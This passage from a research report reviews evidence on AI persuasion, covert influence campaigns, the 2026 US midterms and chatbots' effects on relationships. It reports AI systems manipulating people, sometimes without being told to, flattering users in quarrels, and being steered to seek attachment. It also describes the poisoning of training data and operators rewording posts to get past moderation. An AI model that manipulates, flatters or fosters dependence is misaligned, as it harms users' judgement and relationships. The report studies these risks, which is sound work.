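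In the policy experiments, the model used a manipulative technique in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to and in 8.8% when not. Yet both versions changed people's policy opinions about equally, and more than the cards did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while attacks on other groups were associated with more. The results differed by country and subject, and effects were strongest in finance and weakest in health.

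These experiments show that the model will attempt manipulation when told to, and sometimes without being told. But manipulation may not have caused the changes in opinion, because the researchers counted everyone who changed their mind, including people convinced by an honest argument. Part of AI's advantage may also come from the format, since the control group read cards instead of having a conversation.

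Hidden intent may matter more than emotional tricks. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain in July 2026, in which three groups used the same persuasive chatbot. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect. Disclosure probably doesn't remove the effect, since the participants in Lin's trials knew the AI would try to persuade them and their views still shifted, according to Nature Asia. A covert operator has no reason to disclose anything, so disclosure rules mainly constrain parties and companies that intend to obey the law.

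### Outside a paid experiment

All these trials paid people to take part, whereas the contractor would have to get a stranger to spend 14 minutes typing about public policy unpaid. In the 2025 trials, people could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee but averaged seven, which suggests that the conversations held their interest, though they had already signed up for a study. The 2026 experiments also used paid volunteers, so they don't show how many people would talk to a chatbot without payment. That number could matter more than persuasiveness. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot with an effect of 12 points that talks to one voter in a thousand moves average opinion by 0.012 points, while an advert with an effect of 1 point that reaches half of all voters moves it by 0.5 points.

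Narrow topic coverage is less of a concern than it was. The 2025 trials covered hundreds of issues, and the DeepMind experiments added questions about money and health and included a country outside the West. However, each conversation dealt with one topic, and nobody argued the other side. Voters in a real campaign hear from both sides, and two equally persuasive chatbots might largely cancel each other out. The human persuaders were also strangers communicating by text, so a friend, a doctor or a canvasser at the door might do better than they did.

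The 2025 trials found that between a third and two-fifths of the persuasive effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from their first three experiments, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

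Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, which matters for people who talk to a chatbot every day. Fading also matters less to an attacker who can choose the timing, since a campaign that reaches voters the day before an election only needs the effect to last until they vote.

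## Information manipulation: from changed minds to harm to a society

Persuasion trials measure how far a conversation moves the people who have one. To estimate votes, an analyst also needs to know how many people a campaign reaches, how many of them engage, how much of the effect lasts until polling day, and how many people act on it:

votes moved = people reached × share who engage × effect per person × share that lasts × share who act

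Here, the effect per person means the share of people who change their choice, such as 3 in 100, not a shift in points on an opinion scale.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a campaign can reach all 10 million voters in an election and draws 2% of them into a conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot wins over 3 in 100 of those people, half of the effect lasts, and everyone who is still persuaded votes accordingly:

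10,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.5 × 1 = 3,000 votes

If all 3,000 had planned to vote for the opponent, the gap between the candidates would change by 6,000, because the opponent would lose each vote that the client gained. That would decide the election only if the client would otherwise have lost by less than 0.06% of the vote. Few large elections are that close, but in Florida in 2000, 537 votes out of about six million decided the American presidency. An attacker can rarely tell in advance which elections will be that close.

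### Why reach usually matters most

Changing one factor at a time gives these results:

| Change to the illustration | Votes moved |
|---|---|
| No change | 3,000 |
| The chatbot wins over 6 in 100 people instead of 3 | 6,000 |
| All of the effect lasts instead of half | 6,000 |
| Only 15% of the effect lasts | 900 |
| Two-thirds of the persuaded people vote | 2,000 |
| 0.1% of voters have the conversation instead of 2% | 150 |
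| 20% of voters have the conversation | 30,000 |

Doubling any factor doubles the result, but reach and engagement matter more in practice because they vary more. In the British trials against skilled human persuaders, AI's effect was about 1.4 to 2.7 times theirs. The share of voters who have the conversation could be one in a thousand or one in five, a 200-fold difference.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to measure that share. They first ran trials with 10,417 people, in which chatbots were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates and real campaign adverts. In one trial, the chatbot and a video each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points after five weeks.

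They then bought adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. Even with an offer of $1 for taking part, the 8,253 people who saw the advert produced only 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages, a rate of 0.9%. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the same advert to 130 million American adults would lead to 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, the latter equal to about 0.04% of the audience. They suspect this is an upper limit, because people tend to respond more readily to a university than to other organisations.

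Chen and colleagues also estimate that a vote costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with a video advert, but they reduced only the advert's effect to account for real-world conditions. They surveyed experts on how much of its trial effect an advert would keep in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%. At 14%, the advert's lasting effect would be 0.7 points, and at 5 cents a view each vote would cost about $7. The chatbot deserves a smaller reduction, because someone who chooses to chat probably pays more attention than someone waiting for an advert to finish. Still, these figures don't establish that chatbots win votes more cheaply.

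### Covert campaigns and their audiences

OpenAI regularly reports on covert campaigns that use ChatGPT. It rates their impact on the Breakout Scale, where Category 1 means activity on one platform with no sign of spread, and Category 5 is the second-highest level. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two Chinese campaigns, its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a fake think tank, and its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers one Russian and one Iranian operation.

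| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs" (China) | Short comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement; Category 1 |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Posts promoting a fake think tank | Few views per post; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers each; low Category 3 |
| "Dark Clark" (Russia) | Internal reports, with some fakes | Comments from politicians in several countries; Category 5 |
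| "Bogus Bylines" (Iran) | Editing and pitching articles, writing comments | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |

"Dark Clark" is the only Category 5 operation that OpenAI has reported, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The operators claimed that they posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes how a Polish news report about one event led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest barring people who professed support for Bandera from entry.

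The hoax spread because a school, journalists and a politician each passed it on to an audience they already had. AI played a small part. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and AI-made fakes were a minority of their work. OpenAI also found that the campaigns that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. The Iranian articles appeared in smaller publications, though one of these had nearly two million Facebook followers, according to Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media*. It is unknown how many of those followers read the articles.

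These audience figures could be too high or too low. The Russian operators exaggerated, and asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for. Follower counts can also mislead. In another case, OpenAI warned that a news account with 17,000 followers appeared to have been hijacked, so its followers may never have chosen to follow the propaganda.

But OpenAI can only catch people who use its own models. It reports that China's strategy for such operations emphasises open-weight models run locally, which no outside company can monitor. Exposure doesn't always stop an operator either. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that was making videos with other companies' tools a year after OpenAI exposed it. More careful operators may have larger audiences that nobody has traced to them.

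Propaganda often reached few people before AI, too. Schroeder and colleagues cite research finding that 1% of users saw 70% of the content from Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, and that the operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They add that it also aimed to spread distrust, so it may have partly succeeded even if it changed no votes.

### The American midterms of 2026

Campaigns used far more AI in the midterm elections of November 2026 than two years earlier. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimates that at least $187 million went on adverts made with AI (KPBS, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, 2026). Its figure for the 2024 election cycle was $50,000, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua. More than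 90% of the 2026 money supported Republican candidates, many of whom lost.

Strategists told the American radio network NPR that the adverts hadn't swayed voters, but nobody had a control group, and the losing candidates might have lost by more without them. In Texas, an advert supporting Ken Paxton showed his rival for the Republican Senate nomination dancing with a Democrat. Paxton won the nomination, then lost the general election after his side had run several deepfakes of his Democratic opponent, but neither result shows what effect the adverts had.

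The midterms also tested only some uses of AI. Many of the adverts were obviously artificial, such as one that put prominent Democrats in bronze armour inside a Trojan horse. Known campaigns and their supporters paid to show the adverts to people who couldn't reply. The poor reviews are therefore some evidence that cheap AI video is a bad way to win votes, but they are little evidence about the effects of hidden accounts or long conversations.

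### The argument that the fears are overblown

In their 2023 commentary *Misinformation reloaded?*, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that people were exaggerating the effect of generative AI on misinformation. They considered the fears that AI would make falsehoods more plentiful, polished and personal. They argued that extra falsehoods matter little if the people who want them already have plenty and everyone else ignores them. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* summarises their other points: polish can make a message look less authentic, and better text doesn't improve the systems that deliver messages to chosen people, most of whom pay no attention anyway.

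In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined cases from elections around the world in 2024. Half of the cases weren't deceptive. For each of the other 39, they estimated what a similar fake would cost to make without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. The magazine *Reason* reports that the cost never exceeded a few hundred dollars. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the demand for misinformation deserves more attention than the supply. The security writer Bruce Schneier agrees, and suggests in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* that people share political material to show which side they are on. Someone who posts a fake for that reason may not care much whether it is real.

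*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) looks back at the 2024 elections and concludes that the large effects people had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

The cost argument works best for single items. At $300 each, five thousand fakes would cost $1.5 million, so AI could save a paid operator a lot of money. The 78 cases also include only those that journalists had identified, so a fake that fooled everyone would be missing.

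*Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives a different reason why deceptive deepfakes have been rarer than expected. It finds that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious to limit legal and reputational risks. The Trojan horse advert fits this pattern. But an anonymous contractor abroad has no reputation to protect, so the restraint of known campaigns is weak evidence of how hidden ones will behave.

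### Conversation, false crowds and chatbots as a news source

The sceptics of 2023 were mostly discussing posts and pictures that people glance at. In later persuasion trials, a conversation held people's attention once it started, so the main difficulty is getting people to start one. The 0.9% response to Meta adverts suggests this is still hard for a stranger.

Reaching voters is easier for an assistant that people already use. Xinhua cites a survey in which one in five American voters planned to research a race with AI, and about twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source. If 20% of the voters in the illustration spoke to a chatbot that argued as hard as those in the trials, it would move 30,000 votes. Ordinary assistants are not instructed to argue that way, so an attacker must influence them indirectly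 or own one.

Some people are already trying to influence the public indirectly, through chatbots. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies the same articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the articles are meant for the programs that collect text for language models. Legitimate campaigns also want to shape the answers voters get from chatbots. For example, the progressive group Run for Something launched a service that tracks models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them.

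How often this works is unclear. Researchers at the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots on common election falsehoods between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently pushed back. Newspapers and officials have rebutted famous falsehoods many times, so a chatbot has plenty of accurate text to draw on. An invented story about a candidate for a county office may have no published rebuttal, and planted pages could then supply most of what the chatbot finds.

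AI agents might also make a view look popular. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence. A swarm of agents could therefore plant the same view in several unconnected communities, each time in the local style. The agents could reply under posts that people were already reading, so they wouldn't need anyone to start a conversation. Xinhua quotes Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who exposed the company's internal research, as saying that operators can also keep altering a post until some versions get past moderation.

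Schroeder and colleagues call these harms conditional, because platforms could change what they reward and users could move to smaller groups or trusted outlets. Operators have begun to automate the work, with little success so far. In "Data Center Bandwagon", the other Chinese campaign that OpenAI exposed in June 2026, the operators asked for code to automate logins and interactions across several platforms. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operators' own accounts.

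The sceptics' account fits the visible evidence from elections up to 2026 better than the predictions of disaster do. It is least convincing when applied to AI assistants, because someone who asks an assistant about a candidate is already paying attention.

### Losing trust in true evidence

A society can also suffer if people stop believing true evidence. In a survey by the University of California, San Diego, about 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms, though strategists saw little sign that AI adverts had changed votes. Worry about fakes can evidently spread further than the fakes. In OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), the deceptive activity with the greatest reach on social media was a hoax about the use of AI, not an actual use of it. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some attackers may even want people to discover their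 campaigns, because discovery makes people doubt honest accounts too.

General suspicion doesn't necessarily protect people. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people who read a misleading AI-generated article. Warning them beforehand about AI-generated information lowered their general trust in it, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Correcting the article afterwards reduced that influence, but only the warning and correction together removed it entirely. It is also hard to check whether material is AI-generated. Ahmed reports that most of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested couldn't recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made them themselves.

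To measure this harm, researchers could show people a mixture of true and false reports each year and record how much of each they believe. Suppose people initially believe 80% of the true reports and 30% of the false ones, a gap of 50 points. If they later believe 60% and 10%, they have become more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. If they instead believe 60% and 30%, the gap has shrunk to 30 points because they have lost trust only in the true reports. A survey that only asked "Do you trust the news?" might show the same fall in both cases.

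People might instead trust the same source too much and share its mistakes. Suppose 101 people each independently have a 60% chance of answering a factual question correctly. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If all 101 copy the answer of a chatbot that is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, although no individual has become less accurate. Schroeder and colleagues make the same point about false crowds, since a group's judgement depends on its members judging independently.

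Researchers could look for this by asking several assistants the same questions, noting any mistakes they share, and surveying users and non-users to see who believes them. If the errors were common only among users, that would suggest the assistants had spread them, though people who already held such beliefs might prefer a chatbot that agreed.

### Why there is no yearly probability

Nobody appears to have published a credible yearly probability that AI manipulation will seriously harm a society. Officials can recognise and date an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, but trust declines gradually and for many reasons. Before estimating a probability, analysts would have to agree on how large a decline counts as serious harm and how much of it to attribute to AI.

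A changed election is a clearer event, but few people could detect one. The 3,000 votes in the illustration are 0.03% of the electorate. A simple randomised trial would need about 44 million people in each group, far more than the 10 million who could vote, to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift that small in an evenly split vote. If researchers knew who had talked to the chatbot, they would need only about 17,000 people in each group to detect the lasting 1.5-point shift among those users. Platforms and AI companies may have records of who used it, but outside researchers rarely do. Even with those records, people who choose to talk to a chatbot may differ from those who don't.

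An analyst could instead estimate the probability that a covert campaign moves more votes than the winning margin in a given country. Past election results show how often margins are that small. The probability and size of a campaign are much harder to estimate, because undetected campaigns are missing from the record.

### How bad a changed election is

Even when the facts are clear, people disagree about how much harm a changed election did. Half the country may welcome the result, and economists have no agreed way to value the effect of putting a different government in power. If severity depended on the winner's policies, each party's analysts would calculate a different figure for the same deception. An analyst can avoid this by counting the people a campaign deceived or the votes it changed, and by treating deceit as a harm whoever wins. These counts, however, can't be compared directly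 with deaths from an epidemic.

Counting votes also misses harm that comes through a few people. Hindustan Times relays a CNN report from September 2026 that false AI-assisted intelligence about a Chinese ship nearly led the American military to board it. Such an error could start a conflict without changing any voter's mind. Schroeder and colleagues also describe how automated abuse could drive a journalist or a candidate out of public life. In both cases, very few people are targeted, and the severity depends almost entirely on who they are.

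Opposing campaigns complicate the estimate further, because their effects may cancel out. But the sides won't always be equal. In the 2026 midterms, one party's side accounted for nearly all the spending on AI adverts. Even when the votes cancel out, two campaigns on the scale of the illustration would hold 400,000 conversations, and if both were covert, none of the voters would know who had paid for the conversations.

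## Human relationships: how chatbots could weaken them, and what trials found

Companion apps have users who choose to come back every evening, whereas a covert campaign has to persuade strangers to talk to its chatbot. Some people use general-purpose assistants the way others use companion apps. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults before running a trial. A third had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. A threat model for relationships therefore has to cover assistants as well as companion apps.

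### How a chatbot could weaken relationships

Chatbots could weaken relationships most directly by taking up time that users would otherwise have spent with other people. This can happen even when the user isn't looking for company. A woman who asks a chatbot for a recipe has one less reason to call her mother, and they might have gone on to talk about other things.

A chatbot may also make other people seem like hard work. It answers immediately at any hour and needs no favours, while friends can be busy, misunderstand things and want help in return. After months of effortless conversations with a chatbot, a user might stop seeing friends even though she still has time for them.

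Flattery from chatbots could make quarrels last longer. Suppose a man falls out with his sister over money and describes the argument to a chatbot. The chatbot has only his version, and its training may have favoured agreeing with users. If it tells him he was right, he may decide he has nothing to apologise for.

Users could become more dependent on a chatbot even as they enjoy it less. Psychologists distinguish "liking" an activity from "wanting" to do it. The two usually go together, but a gambler can crave the next bet long after gambling has stopped being fun. A chatbot user in that position would keep spending time on conversations they no longer enjoyed much.

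A company could strengthen all of these mechanisms by designing its app to keep people talking. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of single conversations could also strengthen them. Kirk and colleagues argue that such training favours behaviour that appeals to people at first over behaviour that is good for them in the long run.

### How a chatbot could help

Chatbots can also comfort people at times when they may not want to disturb a friend. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes interviews with 18 users of AI companions, who often turned to the chatbots when they were lonely, grieving or going through a breakup. Many also used the chatbot to practise difficult conversations before having them with someone else, such as a supervisor at work, which could improve those relationships.

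A person with no friends nearby has little human contact to lose to a chatbot, although a comforting one might make finding friends feel less urgent. An AI assistant that shortens the working day could leave more time for other people.

### Trials that gave people a chatbot

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use one of nine versions of a chatbot for four weeks. Each version combined one of three ways of interacting (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with one of three kinds of conversation (open-ended, non-personal or personal). The assigned version had no significant effect on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had.

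The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. The random assignment also doesn't help to explain the result for heavy users, because people decided for themselves how much to chat. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonely people may chat more.

Such a link can be misleading. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely, and half of them become heavy users of a chatbot, compared with a tenth of everyone else. The heavy users then include 100 lonely people and 80 others, so 56% of them are lonely. Among the remaining 820 people, 100 are lonely, or 12%. Heavy users are more than four times as likely to be lonely, even though the chatbot has not changed anyone. If the chatbot then relieved the loneliness of 20 heavy users, 44% of the group would still be lonely, and a survey would make the chatbot look harmful even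 though it had helped.

A comparison group without a chatbot avoids this problem. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike reported a bigger effect on their relationships, but the measure counted good and bad effects alike, and the study did not randomize how humanlike people thought it was.

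That trial had only about 90 people in each group, so a simple comparison could easily miss an effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people differ from one another. A change of 0.4 SD would move an average person past about 16 of every 100 others, and a change of 0.1 SD past about four.

Other trials have had mixed results on whether chatbots relieve loneliness. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 of the university's first-semester students. Each day they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points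 out two weaknesses in what appears to be the same trial. The students who texted each other had met briefly beforehand, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) found that companion apps relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites results in which a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant. In a six-week study, college students assigned a companion designed for wellness had better emotional and general well-being than those not assigned it.

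Some of the disagreement may come from timing. Kirk and colleagues found that friendly chatbots lifted people's mood straight after a conversation, but that this benefit shrank over four weeks. A person can feel less lonely right after a chat without being any less lonely a month later. The app's purpose probably matters too, since a wellness app may encourage sleep, exercise or contact with friends, while another may mainly encourage more chatting.

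### Changing how much a chatbot acts like a friend

Kirk and colleagues used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, and varied how strongly it behaved as if it wanted a relationship. A language model turns a conversation into long lists of numbers and calculates its reply from them. They found a pattern of changes in these numbers that made the model's replies friendlier and more personal, with more jokes, claims to have feelings and expressions of interest in the user. They could add this pattern, called a steering vector, while the model was writing.

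The setting controls how much of the pattern the researchers add. At 0, the model behaves normally. At +1, they add the full pattern, and at −1 they subtract it, which makes the model cold and formal. Users can't override the setting as easily as a written instruction to be friendly.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 people to one of five settings. Participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about emotional and personal subjects or about British politics. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

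The table compares the relationship-seeking settings (above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (below 0). Points are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking settings |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Feeling that it understood the user | +10.3 points |
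| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Social health (loneliness and social ties) | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

Liking and attachment were highest at a moderate relationship-seeking setting of about +0.5 and lower at +1, perhaps because people found the strongest displays of emotion false or uncomfortable. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like Llama at about +0.3, and that newer models were becoming more relationship-seeking. If that trend continued, ordinary assistants would approach the setting that made people most attached.

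How much people liked the chatbots gradually diverged from how much they wanted to keep talking to them. In the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth this lead had fallen to 4 points. Yet people became sadder about conversations ending, by about 2 points a week across all settings and slightly faster with the friendlier ones. Most of this rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study.

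The researchers also looked at each person's ratings over time. For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a signal of dependency forming. Small random changes in someone's ratings could produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show that 23% became dependent. The comparison between groups is more informative. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people given a relationship-seeking version than among those given a relationship-avoiding one. When relationship-seeking behaviour was combined with emotional conversations, the difference was about 9 points.

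These signs of attachment came with neither a measurable improvement in health nor measurable damage to social ties. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on social health was −0.02 to +0.10 SD, so any harm from the friendlier settings within a month was probably tiny. But this result compares friendly chatbots with cold ones, and using any chatbot at all could have a different effect. People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed politics.

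### Flattery and quarrels

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but on average the models told the writers they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

The researchers then tested how flattery affects people. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read an AI response. Those who read a flattering response were 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right than those who read an unflattering one. In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot. Flattery reduced their willingness to put things right by 10%, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. The flattering chatbots were also less likely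 to mention the other person's point of view.

Both experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologised. In the imagined quarrels, the unflattering response agreed with the Reddit readers that the person was in the wrong, so some of the 28% gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. A friend who has heard only one side might also take that side, in which case flattery from a chatbot would be less of a change than the comparison with strangers on Reddit suggests.

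Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared flattering AI with a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering AI did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less. The harm to how people handle conflicts may therefore be smaller when the alternative is a neutral chatbot rather than a critical one.

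Their longer trial gives better evidence that flattering AI can make real people seem less satisfying. It assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. At the end, people with the flattering version rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral version, though they didn't spend less time with others. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and this narrower gap between the two statistically accounted for about 41% of their lower satisfaction.

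People may choose flattery even when they have alternatives. When 500 people tried all three versions unlabelled, 55% said they most wanted to keep using the flattering one, often because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people also trusted the flattering chatbots more and were more willing to use them again. A company that made its chatbot more honest about quarrels might therefore lose users to a competitor.

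### What happened when people stopped using AI

Researchers can also measure the effect by taking AI away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, with the length assigned at random. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked for ChatGPT messages sent from other devices.

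The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD compared with the shorter one, and people saw others in person more often. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. The longer break had no significant effect on mood, general well-being or time spent working.

About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in their collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. In the longer-break group, 8% of responses about changes in social life mentioned asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help that participants would otherwise have sought from AI. This supports the idea that an assistant can replace small everyday contacts as well as long conversations.

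The result needs confirmation. Zhao and colleagues designed the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD, but the effect they found was a third of that size. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who expected a break from AI to improve their social lives may have answered accordingly. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), although other statistical methods for handling the dropouts gave similar results. The trial also left out anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week.

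Removing AI had a clearer effect on loneliness than adding Replika did, but the two trials changed different things. Using a new app for ten minutes a day may change little in someone's life, while an assistant they have used for years may already have replaced many small requests to other people. Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, though how much they used it each day made no difference.

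### Following users for a year

Longer studies mostly observe people who chose to use chatbots, so they have the same selection problem. Repeated surveys help by showing which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, which describes the study as exploratory, Dunn says that turning to AI for companionship can "potentially exacerbate feelings of loneliness".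 That caution is justified because the result depends on how the researchers measured loneliness.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who still used chatbots intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the estimated loss of well-being through this route was only about 0.02 SD for each 1 SD increase in intensity of use. Because the researchers measured time with others only in the second survey, they can't tell whether chatbot use reduced that time or whether people used chatbots because they already spent little time with friends. Heavy users were especially likely to be among the 63% of participants who did not return for the second survey,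 while people with low well-being were more likely to return.

Aalto University reports a study that compared nearly 2,000 Replika users' Reddit posts from the year before they first mentioned the app with those from the year after. Their posts came to show more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of similar people. They also wrote more about their relationships. The university calls it one of the first long-term causal studies of AI companions, but interviews suggest another explanation. If people start using Replika after a death or a break-up, the loss itself may make their posts sadder. Matching them with similar users solves this problem only if the researchers can detect such events in people's earlier posts.

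A single survey is weaker evidence still, although it can show who might be vulnerable. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) summarises a study of 1,131 Character.AI users published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Intense use went with lower well-being among people who had few friends and relatives to confide in, especially when companionship was their main reason for using the app. People who shared more sensitive personal information also had lower well-being, whereas confiding in another person usually goes with higher well-being. But people in distress have more distressing things to share, so the conversations may not have made them feel worse. Users who found their use meaningful or felt proud of it had good well-being scores even when they used the app intensively.

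Experiments with imagined chatbots avoid the selection problem but do not test real use. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research published in *Psychology & Marketing* in which 167 students read about talking to an emotionally intelligent or a robotic chatbot. The emotionally intelligent one raised their ratings of psychological well-being and lowered those of social well-being. In a second experiment with 350 students, the effect was larger when they imagined the chatbot in the room with them. The headline goes well beyond this evidence, because the students judged a scenario and the researchers did not observe their friendships.

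### What users can't tell researchers

Nearly all of these results depend on what users say about themselves, and their answers don't always match other evidence. Just under 12% of the Character.AI users in the Stanford study gave companionship as their main reason for using the app. Yet about half described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and more than 80% of the chat sessions that users donated centred on emotional or social support. Two weeks after the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had taken the longer break reported using AI much less than the other group did, but the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups.

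None of these trials lasted longer than six weeks, so they could miss friendships that fade slowly. The participants were adults and university students, so the trials provide little evidence about younger teenagers, who are still learning how to make friends and settle arguments.

Researchers have collected almost no data from users' partners, friends or children. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone turns from other people to a chatbot, those people lose company and support too. If a student stops coming to dinner, the friend who used to eat with her may eat alone, but a survey of chatbot users would not include the friend. Users may also be poor judges of how their relationships have changed. A father who talks to a chatbot every evening might honestly report that his family life is fine, while his daughter has noticed that he no longer asks about school.

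A trial could recruit couples or flatmates, randomly give a chatbot to one person in half of the pairs, and ask both people about their time together and their quarrels. Researchers could check the user's account against the other person's answers, which would also show whether that person had lost out.

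## Human relationships: estimating harm across a population

For relationships, an analyst multiplies the number of people exposed to chatbots by the average effect on each of them, instead of estimating the chance of a single event:

total harm = people exposed × average effect per person

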